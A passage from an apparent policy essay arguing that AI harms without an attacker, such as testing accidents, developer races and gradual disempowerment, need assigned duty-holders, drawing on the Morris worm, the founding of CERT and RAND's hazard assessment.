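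The history of computer security suggests that this reply is too strong. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a student released a program in 1988 to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made the program, known as the "Morris worm", overwhelm about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Although no enemy was behind the worm, the response included a new organization, the Computer Emergency Response Team, to coordinate help in future incidents. It began with four part-time workers, and a wider network of such teams took more than a decade to build.

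Governments also prepare for dangers that have no attacker. RAND's assessment for the Department of Homeland Security covered asteroids and supervolcanoes alongside AI. Officials can decide who will monitor a volcano and who will evacuate the nearby towns, even though there is no one to punish for an eruption.

When a harm has no attacker, agencies need someone who can carry out a duty more than someone to blame. For accidents in testing, that is usually the developer. For races, it is all the developers together, since a rule that binds only one of them puts it at a disadvantage. Gradual disempowerment is the hardest case, because thousands of companies can each replace ten clerks with an AI system without doing anything a security agency would investigate. A legislature could reserve certain decisions for people, but it would first have to choose which kinds of human influence are worth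 protecting even if work becomes slower or more expensive.
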